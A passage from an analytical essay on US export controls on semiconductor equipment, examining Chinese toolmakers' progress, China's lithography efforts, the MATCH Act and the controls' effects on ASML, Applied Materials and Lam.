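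Still, central planning cannot be the whole explanation. China also subsidized solar power, and it now dominates the production of both solar cells and the machines that make them. An analysis by the equity research firm Bernstein Research, cited by CSIS, found that the complexity of each market and its technology best predicted China's progress. Complexity explains both the success in solar and the slow progress in lithography, while the claim that "communism hinders innovation" explains only the slow progress. False data is also harder to sustain in a chip fab than in a grain ministry, because a bad machine soon lowers the yield. Some failures are also public. Senior figures from SMIC, Yangtze Memory and Naura called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*.

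By mid-2024 Hutcheson described Chinese policy differently. Shanghai Wusheng Semiconductor had gone bankrupt, 23 other chip companies had withdrawn plans to list their shares, and Tom's Hardware's *Major Chinese semiconductor company goes bankrupt* reported that 10,900 chip-related companies had closed in 2023. In *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase*, Hutcheson wrote that this did not mean the industry was in trouble. He explained that China usually gives a market far more money than it can absorb, which creates thousands of competitors. Most never make enough profit to survive, and a few giants remain, as happened with smartphones. He warned that it was "not time to do a victory lap", because competition would intensify.

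In Hutcheson's 2024 account, the state pays companies to enter the market, and those that make a profit survive. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that bureaucrats had replaced the profit motive. Both descriptions can be partly true of China, but the 2024 one removes much of his earlier reason for expecting failure.

The closures continued, with more than 14,000 in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Over 14,000 Chinese Chip Firms Reportedly Shut down in 2024* (2024). These totals cover all kinds of chip companies, and without the number of new companies, they don't show whether weak firms are being weeded out or the industry is declining. The large toolmakers' results are more informative, and they support Hutcheson's reading.

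### What Chinese toolmakers sell

The combined revenue of China's top five toolmakers grew by 473 percent from 2019, Nikkei Asia found, and four of the five reported record profits in 2024. Naura's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. AMEC, which competes with Lam in etching, grew its revenue by 37 percent to 12.4 billion yuan in 2025. Competition also intensified, as Hutcheson had predicted. Margins fell at both companies because Chinese suppliers were undercutting each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

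Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market vary. CSIS calculated that they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, by value, while Bernstein estimated 15 percent. Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, reports that their tools made up 25 percent of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Fabs keep their machines for many years, and Chinese fabs were still buying heavily from abroad, so a ten-point rise in one year seems too fast for all equipment in use. The DIGITIMES figures may describe new purchases instead, or count machines rather than their value.

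Chinese toolmakers are strongest in cleaning, etching, deposition and heat treatment, where Tom's Hardware described them as close to parity with foreign suppliers or ahead of them. That probably applies to older nodes, since CSIS found in late 2024 that Chinese equipment was almost entirely confined to them. In lithography the domestic share is about 18 percent, and in EUV it is zero. Even the 18 percent says little about advanced chips, because SMEE has its largest share in i-line machines, an older type that uses 365nm light, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*

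Some of the growth comes from government requirements. The Chinese government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, and a TrendForce analyst told Electronics360 that a new fab must meet a minimum share of domestic equipment to get its construction licence. A rising domestic share is therefore evidence that Chinese machines are usable, but it doesn't show that fabs would choose them without the requirements.

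### The first Chinese immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. The company is Aishengna, founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

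The term "mass production" overstates the scale, since even 20 machines would be less than a quarter of the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China is thought to have bought in 2024. The Straits Times' source said that the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype is reportedly comparable to the NXT:1950i, which ASML designed in 2008 for 32nm-class chips. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a fab also needs accurate overlay, high speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Hutcheson's warning against treating all DUV systems as the same applies to Chinese machines too.

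A month before the news, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had predicted that China would produce immersion scanners at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the new machines as an embarrassment for that forecast. The five machines still need testing, so they do not refute the forecast, but they make an earlier date more likely. China's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025, so by that standard they were at least a year late.

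### A light source is not a scanner

EUV equipment is much harder to replace. In May 2025 a commenter on X called a Chinese method of producing EUV light a "DeepSeek moment for lithography", after the Chinese AI company whose cheap model had surprised Western competitors that January. Hutcheson (2025) responded in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* that China had "little more than a lightbulb".

The method is called laser-induced discharge plasma, or LDP. A small laser vaporises tin between two electrodes, and an electric current heats the vapour into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML uses laser-produced plasma, or LPP, in which a powerful laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and creates the plasma directly. Hutcheson accepted that LDP was to some extent simpler, smaller, cheaper and more energy-efficient. He thought that LDP made economic sense for inspecting chips but not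 for printing them, and that ASML had chosen the more complex LPP because its higher output made customers far more money.

The light source's output matters because the resist needs a certain dose of light, and most of the light never reaches it. EUV scanners use mirrors because glass absorbs EUV. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. Hutcheson put the Chinese source at one-twentieth of the power of Western technology. With the same mirrors and resist, a wafer that needs 15 seconds of exposure from the stronger source would need five minutes from the weaker one, so an expensive machine would produce very few wafers.

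Hutcheson based his estimate that the technology was 15 years old on a single machine. He wrote that only one EUV scanner with a discharge source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. This gives the age of the Western equivalent, but it does not mean that China needs 15 years to catch up. ASML's production machines use a different kind of source, and a country that knows which approach worked can avoid some of the failed attempts.

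A scanner also has to focus the light, move the photomask and position the wafer to within a nanometre, all in a vacuum. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who build the company's light source mostly do not know how its optics work. Hutcheson was therefore right that a source is not a lithography tool. But he was probably wrong to write that a light source was "all they have". Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that Chinese scientists had completed a full EUV prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, though the project was secret and he could hardly have known about it.

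Former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen machine by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by December 2025. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. Even if the machine prints a chip, that will not show that China can build one alone, because it contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

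The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China should need less time because it has a finished design to copy, but after making one working chip it would still need much more work to build a machine that runs all day in a fab. The experts Jo interviewed in October 2026 doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

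That month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex also showed an EUV source, which uses the same laser-driven approach as ASML's. The company claims that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, and the source is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). Those were about 17 times as powerful as Langdao's 15-watt source. Langdao's 1,000-watt laser converts a little over 2 percent of its power into EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 250 watts would take a laser of about 12,000 watts. The source would also have to run far longer than the 100 hours Langdao reports.

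### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Allen's CSIS study showed that China had set its targets for domestic equipment, including EUV by 2030, before the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips in April 2018. Chinese subsidies also predate the October 2022 rules. AMEC received state investment in 2015, and Naura got $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Opponents of the controls argue that they pushed China into replacing foreign equipment, but Culpium's *China's Chip Self-Sufficiency in One Chart*, an opinion newsletter, cites Allen's study and calls the idea that American restrictions started the push "pure rubbish." Hutcheson's *Re-globalization and the rise of vertical supply chains* similarly traces China's decoupling to its 2015 industrial plan and calls the progress slow but steady.

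But the controls could have accelerated an existing policy. After the ZTE case, Yangtze Memory had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to the company yet. Nikkei Asia's sources described a "golden era" for Chinese toolmakers, as almost all the top chipmakers switched to local machines wherever they could.

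Allen accepted that the controls made China want its own equipment more, but denied that this proved the controls had sped up the equipment's development. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The slowdown is weak evidence against a speed-up, because high growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and Allen suggested stockpiling of foreign machines as another possible cause. His data end in 2024, before much of the reported rise in domestic market share, and leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment companies, which do much of China's work on lithography.

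The controls probably sped up substitution in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese machines were already close enough to foreign ones for a fab to accept some lost yield. In lithography, the controls also cut off the foreign parts and expertise that Chinese engineers needed most. Three people interviewed by Reuters about the Shenzhen project said the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

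## What do the controls do to ASML, Applied Materials and Lam, and to the US lead?

Hutcheson's main objection to sanctions, set out in *Huawei Strikes Back*, is that they limit technology leaders' access to markets, "starving them of the R&D funds" that let them run faster. He drew the lesson from Japan. By his account, its chip giants lost their lead in the 1990s only because "others ran faster".

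"Only" is too strong, because in 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and aimed to give foreign companies a larger share of Japan's market. From 1987 Washington also helped fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. This was closer to what Hutcheson calls a run-faster strategy, which keeps a lead by funding faster innovation instead of denying technology to a rival. The United States did not try to cut Japan's chipmakers off from manufacturing equipment, so their decline is not evidence of whether denial would have worked. It is also no reason to think a country could not run faster and deny technology at the same time.

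### Sales and research since 2022

Hutcheson's argument holds only if the controls reduce toolmakers' sales and those lower sales reduce their research. The three companies' reported results allow a rough test of both. Applied Materials' financial year ends in October and Lam's in June. ASML's figures for China cover machine sales but not servicing.

| Company | Year | Revenue | China's share | Research spending |
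|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2022 | €21.2bn | 14% | €3.3bn |
| | 2023 | €27.6bn | 29% | €4.0bn |
| | 2024 | €28.3bn | 41% | €4.3bn |
| | 2025 | €32.7bn | 33% | €4.7bn |
| Applied Materials | 2022 | $25.8bn | 28% | $2.8bn |
| | 2023 | $26.5bn | 27% | $3.1bn |
| | 2024 | $27.2bn | 37% | $3.2bn |
| | 2025 | $28.4bn | 30% | $3.6bn |
| Lam | 2022 | $17.2bn | 31% | $1.6bn |
| | 2023 | $17.4bn | 26% | $1.7bn |
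| | 2024 | $14.9bn | 42% | $1.9bn |
| | 2025 | $18.4bn | 34% | $2.1bn |

Sales to China rose in the first two years of the controls because Chinese fabs were rushing to buy ahead of new rules and expanding their production of older chips. ASML's Chinese sales more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. The companies would probably have sold even more without the controls, but their research spending still rose from 2022 to 2025, by about 30 percent at Applied and Lam and by more than 40 percent at ASML.

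Lam's 2024 results do not fit well with the second half of the argument, that lower revenue leads to less research. Its revenue fell by 14 percent that year, mainly because memory makers had cut their orders, yet it spent 10 percent more on research. A toolmaker plans its research years ahead and does not cut it in proportion to one year's fall in revenue.

The same results contain the best evidence for Hutcheson's argument. Lam's sales outside China fell from about $12.9 billion to $8.6 billion, while its Chinese sales rose from $4.5 billion to $6.3 billion. Without Chinese customers, Lam would have had much less money during the slump, and its managers might not have kept raising the research budget.

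### What a lost sale costs

In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that a new US rule would cost it $600 million in revenue in its 2026 financial year. The rule, which the Commerce Department had issued a few days earlier, extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. Applied would therefore have needed licences to supply many Chinese customers that it could previously supply without them.

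Applied spent 12.6 percent of its revenue on research in 2025. If that ratio held, the loss would reduce research by:

$600 million × 0.126 = about $76 million

That is about 2 percent of the research budget, or eight days of spending. Applied could also have chosen not to cut anything. It paid shareholders about $6.3 billion in dividends and buybacks in 2025, much more than it spent on research.

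Applied probably avoided most of the loss, because the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule applied for only about the first two weeks of Applied's 2026 financial year, which ended in late October 2026, before the suspension was due to run out.

Losing the Chinese market completely would be far more serious. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That is nearly €9 billion of the €43–45 billion the company forecasts. If ASML spent the same share of sales on research as in 2025, that revenue would fund about €1.3 billion of research, more than a quarter of what the company spent in 2025.

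So far, other customers have more than made up for the decline in Chinese orders. The Economist put ASML's China exports related to DUV machines at about a third of its revenue in 2025. If the 2026 forecasts are right, ASML's sales to China will fall from roughly €11 billion to €9 billion in a year, while its sales to everyone else will rise from about €22 billion to €35 billion. Kotasthane (2026) reported in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* that ASML's sales were €9.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The company raised the midpoint of its full-year forecast by €6 billion, about two-thirds of its expected Chinese sales.

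Kotasthane treats ASML's results as an indicator of spending on AI infrastructure. Applied went through the same change on a smaller scale a year earlier. In 2025 its Chinese sales fell by about $1.5 billion and its other sales rose by about $2.7 billion. Makers of advanced processors and memory were among the strongest buyers, though not all of the increase came from AI.

The reply that AI demand has replaced Chinese demand is therefore correct for now, but it holds only while toolmakers have more orders than they can fill. A machine they cannot sell to China then goes to another buyer, and the controls cost them little. ASML is in that position and plans to expand its capacity for both EUV and DUV machines by 30 percent in each of the next two years, or almost 70 percent in all. If AI companies cut their spending after that expansion, ASML would have many more machines to sell, and the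 loss of Chinese customers would hurt it much more, as it would have hurt Lam in 2024.

Export controls can increase demand for equipment. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, described a chip industry "bifurcating into blocs", with governments paying for local factories. Building the same capacity in several places takes more machines. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying this was positive on balance for ASML, "but that's a bit selfish".

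Hutcheson's argument works better as one about incentives than about cash. A company with plenty of money may still decide against developing a new machine if it can never sell it to a country that provides a fifth or a third of its revenue. There is little sign of this yet at the leading edge. TechInsights' *UV's Geopolitical Horizons*, a 2026 issue of The Chip Insider, reports that Intel is using High-NA EUV for its first high-volume logic product. High-NA scanners raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which in theory reduces the smallest printable half-pitch from about 11.5nm to 7nm. But ASML had started developing them long before 2022. The controls' effect on research starting now will take years to appear.

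The incentive argument also holds that the controls can help Chinese toolmakers. When Lam loses an order for an etching machine, AMEC may win it and spend some of the money on research. Lam then has a stronger competitor, even if its own research budget has not changed.

### Japan, the Netherlands and ASML

The effect on American companies also depends on whether allied governments restrict their own toolmakers. In January 2023, before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to such restrictions, Hutcheson wrote in *Chip War and Upturn Timing* that Japan arguably depended more on good economic relations with China than the United States did, but relied on the United States for its security. Japan's eventual rules reflected both pressures, since they restricted the equipment Washington was worried about without singling out China.

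The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would leave allies with less room for that kind of compromise. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced the bill on 2 April 2026. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says the bill targets "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves. The reason given in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is that AI and other advanced computing are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power".

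The bill gives the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they do not, the United States would enforce its own rules on their companies through a wider foreign direct product rule. The Next Web reported that this rule would cover equipment made anywhere if it contains any American technology. The restrictions apply to any advanced Chinese fab and to named companies including SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no later president acting alone could remove the controls, because they would be in a statute.

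*UV's Geopolitical Horizons* argued that politics was now the biggest obstacle to ASML's growth, and that neither technology nor demand threatened EUV. It has no byline or date, but Hutcheson almost certainly wrote it, because it is an issue of his newsletter and refers to opinions "I've said for years". It appeared after the bill was announced and was online by early September 2026. It described ASML and the Dutch and EU governments as "caught between China and America", both of which had put pressure on Europe. After three scenarios, whose contents are missing, Hutcheson wrote that readers should not be surprised if the MATCH Act was "quietly buried in the trash can of history", though the sentence has gaps where he may have added conditions.

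He had good reasons to expect this. In 2025 Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure on chip sales from the annual defence bill. Europe also opposed the MATCH Act. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of a Politico report. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, an argument close to Hutcheson's own objection to sanctions.

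Sefcovic also said that European controls had no leakage. That is true only in the sense that companies followed the rules. Dutch law allowed ASML to sell many of the immersion scanners China now uses to make 7nm chips, which is why the bill's supporters want to change the law.

Congress was still actively considering the bill in early December 2026. In July, members had moved to add it to the defence bill along with two others on AI chips, and Beijing denounced the plan, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). A spy scandal at Nvidia in November increased support for all three bills. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on a growing consensus for limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, according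 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them.

The MATCH Act is not yet law, but it now has an unusually good chance of passing, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Just before Scott's decision, the head of an advocacy group put the odds that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Hutcheson could not have foreseen the scandal, but he was partly right about resistance to the bill, since negotiators have softened it. Earlier versions banned servicing restricted machines in China outright, while the current version would require ASML to get American permission.

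IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China this year, so it is a worst case. The company could probably keep some servicing income under the softened text, and it could still sell older machines that the bill does not cover.

### Selling weaker chips to China

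In August 2025 Hutcheson thought that American policy was moving closer to his view. The Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Hutcheson (2025), in *Sleepwalking towards conflict*, called this a "huge tactical pivot" from restriction to a run-faster strategy. He wrote that the old policy had relied on the false assumption that the Chinese were not smart enough to develop their own technology.

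He compared the weaker chips to a Trojan Horse. Each chip a Chinese company buys from Nvidia replaces one from Huawei, so the money for research goes to America instead of China. The 15 percent payment to the US government works against this, because it would take more from each sale than Nvidia typically spends on research, which was about 10 percent of revenue in its 2025 financial year. The sale could still be worthwhile, because Nvidia's profit margins are very high and Huawei would lose the whole order.

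The plan also depends on China buying the chips. Hutcheson added that the Chinese government "knows this", and Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying them that month. The US government later allowed some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, Faisal reported. Those sales kept some money from Chinese rivals, though Huawei's planned increase in production suggests that it has not run short of customers or funds.

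Congress may now reverse the pivot. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

Hutcheson was writing about chips, and his reasoning applies only partly to chipmaking equipment. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia processor gets computing power but can't use it to manufacture more processors, whereas SMIC can use an imported scanner to print Huawei's chips for many years. Selling the scanner takes revenue from any Chinese toolmaker that makes a comparable machine, but it also helps a Chinese chipmaker compete with Nvidia.

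Whether refusing to sell does more to help Chinese toolmakers or to limit Chinese chip production depends on the machine. Chinese toolmakers already sell usable alternatives for etching and deposition at older nodes. Refusing to sell those machines gives AMEC and Naura more customers and does little to stop production, so Hutcheson's case for selling them is strong. His case is weak for immersion scanners, because until 2026 ASML's sales in China took almost no business from Chinese competitors and supplied the one machine that Chinese fabs could not get at home.

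The House Select Committee's investigation supports this distinction, as does McGuire's testimony that China's advanced chips depended on imported immersion machines. The committee found that China provided 39 percent of the five largest toolmakers' sales in 2024, and argued that these sales had helped build the industry the US government was trying to hold back. On that evidence, the scanner sales paid for some of ASML's research but also gave Huawei a way to replace the chips it had once bought from TSMC. The sales did little for the American lead in AI chips, since ASML had enough other customers to keep increasing its research.
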